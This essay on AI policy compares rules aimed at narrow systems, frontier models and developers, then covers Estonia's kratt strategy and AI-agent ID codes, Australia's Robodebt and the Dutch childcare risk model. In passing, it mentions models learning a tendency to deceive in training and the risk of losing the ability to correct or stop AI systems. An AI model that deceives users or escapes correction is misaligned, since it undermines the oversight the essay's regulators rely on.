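# Narrow autonomous systems or superintelligence: what governments choose to make AI policy about

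## Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence as objects of policy

AI policy consists of the laws, budgets, purchasing rules and public institutions through which governments promote, use and restrain artificial intelligence. Governments disagree about which kinds of AI it should address. Some write rules for software that does a single job, such as sorting benefit claims or ranking job applicants. Others also make policy for AI that could do most intellectual work, or for superintelligence, which nobody has built. Officials who expect a biased ranking tool will hire different people and write different laws from officials who expect an AI system that deceives its developers.

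Narrow AI is AI that people build or use for one kind of task, such as reading licence plates or scoring loan applications. Much of the troublesome software discussed as narrow AI contains no machine learning, so the wider term "bounded system" is useful. It covers any system whose task, setting and powers someone has fixed in advance, whether it runs on a neural network or simple arithmetic. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or helps an official or a firm make one.

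General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Older official texts also call it "strong AI". Researchers differ on which people to compare it with. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult and borrows test batteries that psychologists give to people.

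Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI that would reliably outperform roughly a whole research field: tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, does not qualify because it is superhuman only at Go.

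Much recent law on advanced AI concerns general-purpose models rather than AGI or superintelligence. A general-purpose model is a trained model that people can put to many uses its developer never specified. The law focuses especially on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The terms vary. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists "dual-use foundation models" in a US executive order (since revoked) and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act, and warns that the phrases are not synonyms.

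Some critics would drop talk of AGI altogether. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, calls AGI an arbitrary term without a clear definition and praises the White House for leaving it out of that year's AI Action Plan. This seems right as an objection to writing "AGI" into a statute, since a court would struggle to say when AGI had been reached. But it is not a reason to leave frontier models out of policy, since they already exist and many of their developers are aiming at AGI.

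### Autonomy, generality and capability

People arguing about "advanced" AI often conflate three properties that vary separately. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person, generality is how many kinds of task it can do, and capability is how well it does them. A speed camera that reads a licence plate and issues the fine is autonomous and narrow. A chatbot that only answers questions is general but barely autonomous, because somebody has to act on the answer before anything happens.

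"Levels of AGI", a framework that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, was an influential attempt to distinguish performance, generality and autonomy. As *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reports, the framework defines performance as the depth of a system's capabilities and generality as their breadth. Autonomy has its own axis and doesn't affect a system's level, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with defining autonomy's role precisely. The levels are based on percentiles of skilled adults. AlphaGo rates as "virtuoso", at the 99th percentile, in a single game, while the language models of the time rated only as "emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, across a great many tasks.

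Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, built scales from 0 to 5 for autonomy and generality. They added one for efficacy, which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. They scored four systems, all of them now old:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 1 |
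| ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 2 | 4 |

These scores are judgements, so the difference between a 2 and a 3 is not reliable, but the ordering is still useful to a regulator. The car is the most autonomous of the four and can kill someone, but it can only drive, so a road-safety authority can regulate it. Language models are harder to classify. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a model's profile can change greatly once a developer connects it to tools, so an assessment of the model alone can become outdated even if the model itself stays the same.

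A developer can turn a chatbot into an AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps on someone's behalf, using tools or accounts. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of the term. OpenAI emphasizes that an agent accomplishes tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A statute about "agents" could therefore cover different products depending on whose definition the drafter used.

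A program with little generality or capability can harm large numbers of people if it acts on thousands of cases and nobody checks. Loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is a different risk and probably becomes serious only when autonomy, generality and capability are all high.

### What a rule can attach to

Suppose a supermarket chain receives thousands of applications for a few hundred jobs. It rents screening software from a vendor, which built it on a general-purpose language model from a large AI company. The model reads each CV and ranks the applicants, and recruiters look only at the top of the list. A legislator who wants to prevent unfair rejections, or more serious harms, can write rules about the use, the model, the developer or the resulting harm. That choice determines which of the three firms has to act. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI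 Safety Regulation* (2025) points out that rules for the firms that adapt a model may miss the much larger firms that direct the technology's development.

A use-based rule applies to a system because of what the system is for. The EU's AI Act began from this idea. It sorts systems into risk tiers by intended use and potential harm, as *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) describes. The supermarket would have duties because it is hiring, and a simple scoring program could bring the same duties as a language model.

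Texas legislators considered a bill of this type, HB 1709, until March 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use it to show how much such rules can cover. The bill would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI that makes decisions with a material effect on a person's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have to complete an assessment for advertising a job on social media, where an algorithm picks who sees the advertisement, or for drafting the job description with a chatbot. (Their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted as a user, but the same would apply to a supermarket chain.) They also argue that users can't detect some dangers. For example, a personnel manager filling in an impact assessment will not find a tendency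 to deceive that a model picked up in training.

A model-based rule applies because of a property of the model itself, usually its training compute, which is the number of arithmetical operations used to train it. The amount above which the rule applies is called a compute threshold. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives three reasons for using compute thresholds: compute tracks capability closely within a given type of model, regulators can measure it, and a high threshold spares small firms.

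California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of compute. Their developers would have had to write safety plans to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The bill would have done almost nothing for the supermarket's applicants. The AI company might have had to write a plan, but the plan would not have been about CVs, and a vendor could have avoided the rule by switching to a smaller model that rejected the same people. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that compute is also a poor guide to the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers. It could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and its training almost certainly used less compute than the bill's threshold.

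**The developer.** Ball and Ramakrishnan would place the duties on the company instead. Their sample wording covers any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Theft of an algorithm and sabotage by an employee are not properties of any model, and neither use-based nor model-based rules would cover them.

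This approach would probably impose no duties on the supermarket or its vendor, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say they are not trying to regulate narrow systems. The approach also has weaknesses within its intended scope. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that developer-based rules work poorly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that they can favour established firms or become mere paperwork.

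The oldest approach is to make policy about harm, leaving the technology alone and letting people sue when it harms them. Job applicants are already doing this in *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2023 case that applies ordinary discrimination law to a large supplier of personnel software. Workday's customers do the hiring, but according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the judge accepted that Workday could count as the employers' "agent" because they had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates.

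In June 2026 the judge let most of the newer claims go ahead, including one that the software screens people out based on signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools look only at qualifications. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company asked the court on 10 November to break up that group, and described itself as a vendor that had made none of the disputed decisions. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

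A lawsuit of this kind has the advantage of needing no definition of AI, but it is slow and cannot begin until the victim finds out what happened. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, yet there have been few suits, partly because applicants often do not know that software has screened them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a problem of scale. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police could pursue every one of them without the model's developer facing any consequences. A right to sue afterwards is also of little use against a catastrophe.

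### "Speculative" as a label with a date

General-purpose models and agents are now mass products, and they are doing things that recently looked far off. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The problem was 167 years old, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open one in their field. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it has passed several independent checks. No person can usefully read it, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how human experts have unpacked an earlier AI proof of that weaker hypothesis.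 Outside mathematics, Genewein and colleagues report that AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system.

Superintelligence remains a forecast, and the data behind it is about inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms add another factor of 3. Together these give about 11, which they round down to 10, so three more years at this rate would increase effective compute a thousandfold. The effect on AI capabilities is unknown. They allow that progress may stall near human level, or that AI may matter about as much as the internet did, but say that nobody can rule out further acceleration. In their view, today's models already beat people at many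 tasks but are not yet general enough to count as AGI.

They also say that within a decade human-level AI went from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. An official who calls a capability speculative may therefore be right at the time but wrong once the law takes effect.

In 2023 Chatham House, a London policy institute, criticised governments for commonly defining AI as technology that can do tasks which ordinarily require human intelligence. It argued that this definition extends policy from existing technologies to an unlimited set that "may not yet exist for years to come, if they ever do". As a result, it said, government strategies were giving conjectured benefits the same weight as documented harms, and one proposed including AI in the specifications of other publicly funded investments. It recommended that officials ask what type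 of AI they were discussing, who had built it, whether it was built for the purpose in question, and whether it was in use or only a concept.

Some of the evidence is out of date. Chatham House cited driverless cars, which companies had not then deployed at scale, as a sign of AI's limits, but Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities. Chatham House did also write that breakthroughs might be just around the corner and that nobody could say when. The argument about harm still holds, because a ranking tool that wrongly rejects an applicant harms that person however capable other AI systems become.

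Whether a flexible definition of AI is a fault depends on what the definition is used for. A government that subsidises anything called AI will waste money on things that do not work, but one that wants the power to inspect whatever laboratories build next has good reason to leave the definition open. Estonia's official term, *kratt*, is narrower and means a practical AI application.

Estonia, Australia, the Netherlands, Canada, New York City, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China have all had to deal with some part of this range. Why did each government focus where it did, what did that let it do, and what did it miss? Does work on bounded systems prepare a government for more general ones, or does it use up the staff and money needed to deal with them?

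## Estonia: from single-purpose tools to registered agents

Estonia has about 1.4 million people and runs most of its public services online. Its AI policy began in March 2018, when the Government Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the economics ministry announced an expert group to write a bill. The bill was to allow "kratts, i.e. fully autonomous information systems, in all areas of life", according to the Government Office of Estonia's *Estonia will have an artificial intelligence strategy* (2018). The group was also to draft a national AI strategy, and it had until April 2019.

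Marten Kaevats, an adviser at the Government Office, acknowledged that most AI applications then in use were not very complex, but he expected significant changes within a few years. He worried about who would be legally responsible for a decision made without human involvement, since even the maker of a learning algorithm cannot always explain why it reached a decision.

### How "kratt" came to mean narrow AI

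By the time the group reported in May 2019, it had narrowed its definition of a kratt. According to Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019), the project's initiators first used the word for fully automatic systems, whether narrow or "strong" (general). They concluded that Estonia should keep to narrow AI "at first" because strong AI did not exist yet, and "kratt" came to mean a practical application that performs one specific function.

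In Estonian folklore, a kratt is a servant creature that may harm people if its owner leaves it unattended. The taskforce chose the name partly because 67% of Estonians wanted the state to be rather careful with AI, while about a third thought AI could bring many benefits.

The 2018 announcement was about autonomy, while the narrower 2019 definition of a kratt was about generality. Estonia's existing kratts had little of either. By May 2019 its public bodies had 16 AI systems in use or in testing, up from a few a year before, and none was fully autonomous. The road administration used AI to predict the condition of roads, the agricultural registry to check whether farmers who received support had mown their meadows, and the police to predict where highway patrols would be needed. In all three cases, officials made the decisions with advice from the software.

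Some software in Estonia was already making decisions. The taskforce's legal chapters mention speeding fines that the state issues from speed-camera photos, and court orders for payment, which the law had allowed software to prepare since 2014. The taskforce included neither among its examples of kratts, which it distinguished from traditional software that follows logic written by a developer. The term "kratt" therefore covered learning systems that only gave advice, but probably not simpler programs that imposed fines.

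The definition also caused trouble inside the civil service, where one institution delayed a project because its staff could not agree on what "kratt" and "machine learning" meant.

The taskforce's typical example of narrow AI was a customer-service chatbot. That was reasonable in 2019, but an agency today would probably build one on a general-purpose model. Under a definition based on function, the chatbot would still count as narrow AI, even though the model behind it is not narrow.

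### Why Estonia started with small tools

Siim Sikkut, the official who chaired the taskforce, wrote in his foreword that the main motive was Estonia's need to become more productive while its working-age population shrank. Estonia's output per head was about 77% of the EU average, and the taskforce thought that growth from putting more people to work had nearly run out. It left job losses and retraining out of its plan because Estonia was short of workers and two other ministries were already dealing with retraining.

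The labour shortage is a good argument for automation, but not for narrow AI in particular. A country short of workers would want general AI even more, but in 2019 it could buy only narrow systems, such as a model of road surfaces for its road administration. The shortage was also a reason to go beyond the reassuring idea of software that merely helps officials, because a system that completes a task saves more work than one that only advises. The taskforce recognised this and proposed abolishing legal requirements for human participation, such as signing a document, wherever a procedure could run without a person and nobody's rights depended on having one involved.

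Estonia's existing digital state was another reason. The taskforce described kratts as its next step, and noticed that other countries' AI plans paid little attention to the public sector, so a country that moved quickly could stand out. But the taskforce's own interviews suggested that the digital state was a weaker foundation than advertised. Nobody had an overview of the data that agencies held. Free-text notes in health records delayed medical projects, and cleaning data could use up a large part of a project's budget. Several projects had stalled for more than a year because the agency could not hire a specialist and would not accept an outside project manager. Less digitised states could expect even more trouble with single-purpose models.

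The taskforce wanted to learn by running as many pilots as possible in as many areas as possible, and it declined to pick priority fields. Its plan covered two years, and a long-term strategy would follow once there was experience to base it on. An existing EU-funded scheme suited this approach. Each project could receive up to 100,000 euros, of which the agency had to provide 15%, and the agency did not have to return the money if the project failed.

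That seems right for a government that does not know which uses will work. But an agency learns only about what it pilots. Officials can learn from a road model how to buy software and clean data, but they can learn very little from it about a system that can be given almost any task.

Ten institutions used kratts in 2019, and the target was 25 by the end of 2020. The number of reusable software components was to rise from none to five. The number of kratts was to reach 50 by 2021 under the government's digital agenda, or by the end of 2020 in the taskforce's costing. None of these targets measured whether kratts helped anyone. But the taskforce did propose a standard method for assessing a kratt's impact, and it wanted developers to build in monitoring because a model's predictions can get worse as the world changes. When the taskforce reported, Estonia had not started any activity of its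 own to keep kratts working after launch.

### What Estonia spent

The taskforce put the initial investment for 50 kratts at 7–8 million euros, or roughly 150,000 euros each. The national strategy that followed committed at least 10 million euros for 2019–2021. The table lists these sums with some of the taskforce's other figures and a recent one from the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament.

| Purpose | Euros | Status |
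|---|---|---|
| 50 kratts in the public sector | 7–8 million | Estimate, 2019 |
| National AI strategy, 2019–2021 | At least 10 million | Government commitment |
| Estonian language technology | 800,000 a year | Running in 2019 |
| Research on AI decision support for state bodies, to October 2021 | 805,260 | Running in 2019 |
| More AI teaching and research students, first four years | About 5 million | Proposed, 2019 |
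| Digitalising firms outside manufacturing | Up to 50 million | Proposed, 2019 |
| Projects of the Eesti.ai programme | 10.98 million | In the 2026 supplementary budget bill, after first reading |

These sums overlap, so adding them up would double-count some of the money. By far the largest is for ordinary digitalisation. Many Estonian firms did not yet have the data that a kratt would need, and the taskforce thought they had to deal with that first. The Eesti.ai money is meant to improve people's AI skills and make the public sector more efficient. The amount in one supplementary budget is about the same as the old strategy's minimum for three years.

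The scale of Estonia's spending largely explains its focus. Its minimum commitment for three years of national AI policy was about a tenth of the $100 million training cost at which California's SB 1047 would have begun to cover a model. The taskforce thought Estonia probably could not afford high-performance computing on its own, and recommended a 2-million-euro share in a European programme. A state in this position can become a "smart customer" for AI, as the taskforce wanted, but it has little say over how the largest developers build their models, except through the EU.

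### Kratts as human tools

Lawyers on the taskforce examined the bill the government had promised in 2018 and advised against a special "kratt act". They reasoned that a kratt performs tasks set by people, so it directly or indirectly expresses some person's intention, even when it has been given a lot of freedom. They expected this to hold for the foreseeable future, and said nobody knew of any "super agents" that could operate independently and have intentions of their own. They concluded that the law could continue to address people and needed changes in places but no fundamental overhaul.

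They rejected legal personality for AI on similar grounds, writing that it would create "illusionary legal certainty" and leave liability unsolved. Presumably their reasoning was that software owns nothing, so a victim who won a case against a program could collect money only if a person or company had to pay on its behalf. In that case, the victim might as well sue that person or company.

The taskforce also rejected a central register of autonomous technologies, calling it "unreasonable anticipatory regulation". It thought open standards and information exchange could serve the same purpose.

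The remaining question was who is liable for damage a kratt causes. When a public body uses a kratt to exercise public power, the kratt's actions count as the body's own, and the state cannot avoid liability by blaming a programmer's mistake or bad data. If the authority did too little to make sure the kratt worked properly, before or after launch, the law should treat the damage as wrongfully caused by the authority. Between private parties, a kratt's actions count as its user's.

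For dangerous uses, the taskforce looked to strict liability, under which a person pays for harm even without being at fault. Estonian law already applies this to cars and other sources of increased danger, and the only defence is force majeure. The user of a risky autonomous system would pay the victim and could then try to recover the money from the developer or manufacturer. Insurance, voluntary or compulsory, could spread the cost. The taskforce saw no immediate need for new liability rules and left judges to decide, case by case, which kratts were dangerous enough for strict liability. But it wanted criminal law changed so that prosecutors could attribute a crime committed through a kratt to a particular person or company.

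A strength of this scheme is that it answers Kaevats's question without opening the black box. The taskforce's principle was that whoever benefits from self-learning software should bear the risk of its errors, "even if the system is unpredictable", so a victim doesn't have to explain the algorithm to find the right defendant. The principle applies whether the system is narrow or general.

It is weaker where the user is an ordinary person and the manufacturer is at fault. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. An injured consumer has to prove the damage and its cause, and the taskforce conceded that the technology might make that impossible.

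The remark about super agents described AI in 2019, and nobody was assigned to check whether it remained true. The taskforce proposed a permanent working group to monitor the action plan, follow AI developments in the EU and neighbouring countries, and begin a long-term strategy, but the group's tasks did not include watching for the strong AI whose absence had justified the narrow definition.

### One kratt at work: profiling jobseekers

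The Unemployment Insurance Fund, which pays benefits and helps people find work, was among the first users. Its system profiled jobseekers and suggested vacancies to them.

Suppose a bookkeeper loses her job at 56. The model has learned from earlier cases that people like her seldom return to office work, so it suggests shop and cleaning jobs. Her counsellor has a full waiting room and accepts the suggestion. Six months later she is earning much less in her new job than she did before.

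By the taskforce's reasoning, the fund is responsible and cannot blame the company that built the model. But the jobseeker would have trouble using that rule. The system's suggestion is probably not a decision she can appeal, and she never saw the vacancies it left out. To claim damages, she would have to show that a better list would have got her a better job. The human in the loop was supposed to be the safeguard, but may make things harder for her because the fund can say the counsellor made the choice.

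Data protection law raises another difficulty. Agencies may use only as much personal data as they need, and only for the purposes for which they collected it. A model that predicts careers works better with more data, and some of it will come from records that the state created for other reasons. The taskforce described both tensions in general terms. It cited speeding fines as a case where the law was in order, because the Traffic Act expressly allows the processing. It wrote that other public uses would need similar rules in the future, although its list of kratts already in use included the jobseeker system.

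The system also fell outside the group that the taskforce singled out for further study, kratts that directly affect people's life and health. Software whose mistakes lead to a lost subsidy or a bad job placement is not in that group, although it can affect thousands of people at once.

### The general law that Estonia dropped

In 2020 the Ministry of Justice revived the idea of a general law, despite the taskforce's advice. It published a drafting intention, the paper an Estonian ministry circulates before writing a bill. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would apply directly in every member state, and Estonia abandoned its own law in favour of the EU's.

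This was a sensible choice, because a national law would have been out of date within a few years and Estonian companies would have had to learn two sets of rules. The taskforce had itself advised tying Estonia's work to the EU's, including its definition of AI. But the timing of general rules for the kratts already in use now depended on negotiations in Brussels.

Policy continued through smaller measures. *Tehisintellekti tegevuskava 2024–2026*, the AI action plan of the economics, justice and education ministries, again begins with a chapter on the public sector. The Ministry of Justice also drafted amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act to regulate official decisions that a computer issues automatically. This is roughly what the taskforce had recommended instead of a kratt act.

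In February 2026 the University of Tartu's law faculty criticised the draft in an opinion sent to the ministry, *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026). The faculty said that the bill would have important effects on fundamental rights and that the ministry's explanatory memorandum had not paid enough attention to them.

### A code for AI agents

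By 2026 people were letting AI agents handle their email, bank accounts and shopping, and the government returned to the question of autonomous systems. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) announced that the advisory board of Eesti.ai, Prime Minister Kristen Michal's AI programme, had agreed on 17 June to create "AI ID codes". Michal said that people must be able to tell whom an agent represents, what it may do and who is responsible for the result.

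At present, a user who wants an agent to do something often has to give it access to everything. Under Michal's plan, one agent might only view data, another might prepare a document or draw up a payment, and a third might spend money up to a set amount. The state would bound each agent's powers in advance without limiting its abilities, so a general-purpose model that could do almost anything on a computer would be allowed to do only a few things in the user's name.

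This is a clever way for a small country to deal with general AI. Estonia cannot influence how OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model, but it controls its public services and national identity system, and an agent must go through both to file an Estonian tax return.

The bill followed in the autumn, and the government allowed 12 days for comments. Practitioners, state bodies and lawyers all criticised the draft, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости. The other ministries did not comment, and by the deadline the State Chancellery (also called the Government Office) was the only government body that had approved the draft.

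The most serious criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state. In 11 pages of comments, described in Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), Cybernetica called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared. It said the draft could be dangerous if adopted unchanged and advised the ministries not to approve it.

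Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, said that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need a way, about as secure as an Estonian ID card, to prove its identity and sign things. If a woman gives her agent broad authority over her bank account and her dealings with the state, and the agent is less secure than her card, a thief can take control of the agent instead of stealing the card. The state would then have added an easier way to break into a system that people trust because it is hard to break into.

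The government scaled back its plan, which would have let both people and companies register agents and let one person have several. Now only individuals could register, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. This repeats the pilot method of 2019. It limits the damage if Ansper is right, but it leaves out companies, which do much of the reporting and form-filling that Michal wanted to hand over.

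Economy minister Liina Vahtras also said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. The codes would not give agents an identity of their own, she said, correcting an impression created by the June announcement.

The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026. Teige (2026) reported in *Estonia’s Code for AI* that it would amend the Public Information Act so that people can register a unique agent code. The official aim is to let services tell whether a person or an agent is acting, and to keep an agent's actions safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. Supporters called it a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). The Riigikogu has not yet passed the bill, and the next parliamentary election is due in March 2027.

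### Two registers, seven years apart

Estonia's cabinet has approved a register that looks a lot like the one the country's own experts called unreasonable in 2019. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because the earlier register would have listed autonomous technologies, while the new one would record which person a given agent acts for. Both the taskforce and Vahtras also refuse to treat software as a legal person and want to trace each action back to a human.

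People now use agents to buy plane tickets with their own credit cards, so the taskforce's complaint that a register would be "anticipatory" no longer applies. But the taskforce also thought that standards could work better than a register, and Cybernetica's objection gives that view new support. A shared technical standard for how an agent proves its authority would help even without a register, while a register might do harm if it lacked strong authentication.

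Registration also has a gap, because the bill would let people register an agent but doesn't appear to require it. If someone gave an agent her password instead, her bank couldn't tell the agent from her. The code would identify the agents of careful users, who probably don't cause most of the trouble. Services could close part of the gap by refusing unregistered agents, but they would first have to recognise them.

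The state's own services are not ready for agents either. An agent's code is of little use until the institution receiving it can read it and knows what the agent may do. The Information System Authority (RIA), the agency responsible for much of Estonia's digital infrastructure, has a separate project for this. According to RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the identity plan deals with how a user gives an agent authority, while the project deals with how an institution checks that authority, allows the right actions and records who was responsible. RIA is still looking into how far the existing identity and data-exchange systems can support this.

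The old liability rule also fits less well than it did in 2019. It suited the Unemployment Insurance Fund, which chose its software, could test it and had lawyers. An agent's user has none of these advantages. If her agent misreads a page and signs her up for a two-year phone contract, the rule treats that as her own act, and the agent code makes it easier to prove. She can try to recover her money from the model's developer, probably a company in California, but she will face the burden of proof that the taskforce had already described as a possible dead end. The register would show whose agent it was, but it would not shift the loss to the developer who could have prevented the mistake.

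Estonia does test general-purpose models in a limited way. The Institute of the Estonian Language ranks large language models by their Estonian, their knowledge of Estonian culture and their resistance to propaganda. It found that cheaper models often do worse in Estonian, which matters to a ministry choosing a chatbot. These are sensible tests for a small language community, and a foreign laboratory might not bother to run them. They do not show whether a model would deceive its users or misuse the access they give it. Estonia depends on the developers and the EU for that.

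## Two benefit systems that caused mass harm: Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

While Estonia's taskforce worked out who should be responsible for a self-learning program, two other governments did great damage with simpler methods. Australia demanded money from about 433,000 people based on a division calculation. The Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to choose whom to check, but it ruined families mainly through a repayment rule that officials could have applied by hand.

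### How averaging created false debts

Australia works out many social security benefits by the fortnight. What a person gets depends on what she earned in that fortnight, and she reports her earnings as she goes. The tax office holds income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. From about July 2015 to November 2019 the Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, later called Robodebt, that compared the two. The Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, describes how it worked:

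1. The department took a person's income for a period from the tax office.
2. It spread that income evenly over the period to get an assumed income for each fortnight.
3. It compared the assumed income with what the person had reported, to find possible overpayments.
4. It told the person to explain the difference. If she did not supply enough information, it declared that she owed a debt.

Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars from July to December, or 2,000 a fortnight, and nothing from January to June. She claims benefits only for the 13 fortnights without work and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her income over the year assigns 1,000 dollars to each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. Someone earning 1,000 dollars would get only 200, so the system calculates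 that she was overpaid 400 dollars a fortnight, or 5,200 dollars in all. She owes nothing. The tax office's figure and her reports were both correct, and the only error was to spread her income over fortnights when she earned none.

Suppose a man has the same job but claims benefits during the months when he works, and hides his wages. His averaged income is also 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so averaging produces the same 5,200-dollar debt for him as for the honest claimant, although he owes 7,800.

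The method works only for people whose earnings are steady all year. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the later inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours. The method works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The woman in the example could have cleared herself with payslips, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, and few people keep payslips that long.

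The department collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. According to Beach, it unlawfully asserted debts of at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars and recovered about 751 million from some 381,000 people, an average of nearly 2,000 dollars each. Some of them did owe money, and the settlement has a category for people whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the sum taken from them.

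### What Australian officials knew

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that the law required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the proposal going to cabinet said it would not need any. The inquiry's report, which Beach quotes, found that the proposal avoided the problem by leaving out the word "averaging" and falsely stating that the way of assessing income would not change. The government expected the whole package to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years, mostly from this measure.

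APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, yet the scheme ran for almost three more years. During that time the government also had legal advice that averaging alone could not support a debt, and an administrative tribunal had repeatedly rejected the method.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which began work in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, concluded that the department's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Its July 2023 report called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*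 repeated that passage on the day the report was published. The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* lists 57 recommendations, including one for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions. The commission also referred individuals for possible civil and criminal action in a chapter that remains sealed.

The government settled a class action in 2021 for about 112 million dollars, on top of refunds. The commission then published thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class used them to reopen the case, arguing that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 the court approved a further 475 million dollars in compensation, plus up to 73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether the officials committed misfeasance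 in public office.

About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). People the government took money from can receive a fixed 1,750 dollars without providing evidence, and people who never paid but can show a loss can receive 1,000 dollars. Anyone who thinks these amounts are too low can ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of 50,000 dollars for psychiatric illness. Close relatives of some people who died can also claim. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028.

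The New Daily reports that the programme cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars, probably including refunds. The government therefore lost more than it had hoped to save.

### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch government covers part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96% for the poorest. It pays in advance and settles the final amount afterwards, so a parent whose circumstances change may have to pay some of it back.

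In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the benefit, began to use a "risk classification model" to find applications that might contain errors. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model had several dozen weighted risk factors, and each factor that an application matched added points to its risk score. Developers had built the model by comparing past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, so a new application scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. The model also adjusted itself over time without a programmer changing it.

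Each month the model scored every application, and an official manually checked the 100 with the highest scores. The figure of 100 a month comes from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision in which the Dutch privacy regulator fined the finance minister. The official did not learn why an application had scored highly, but could label the parent a fraudster. According to Amnesty International, the parent's payments also stopped as soon as the application was selected.

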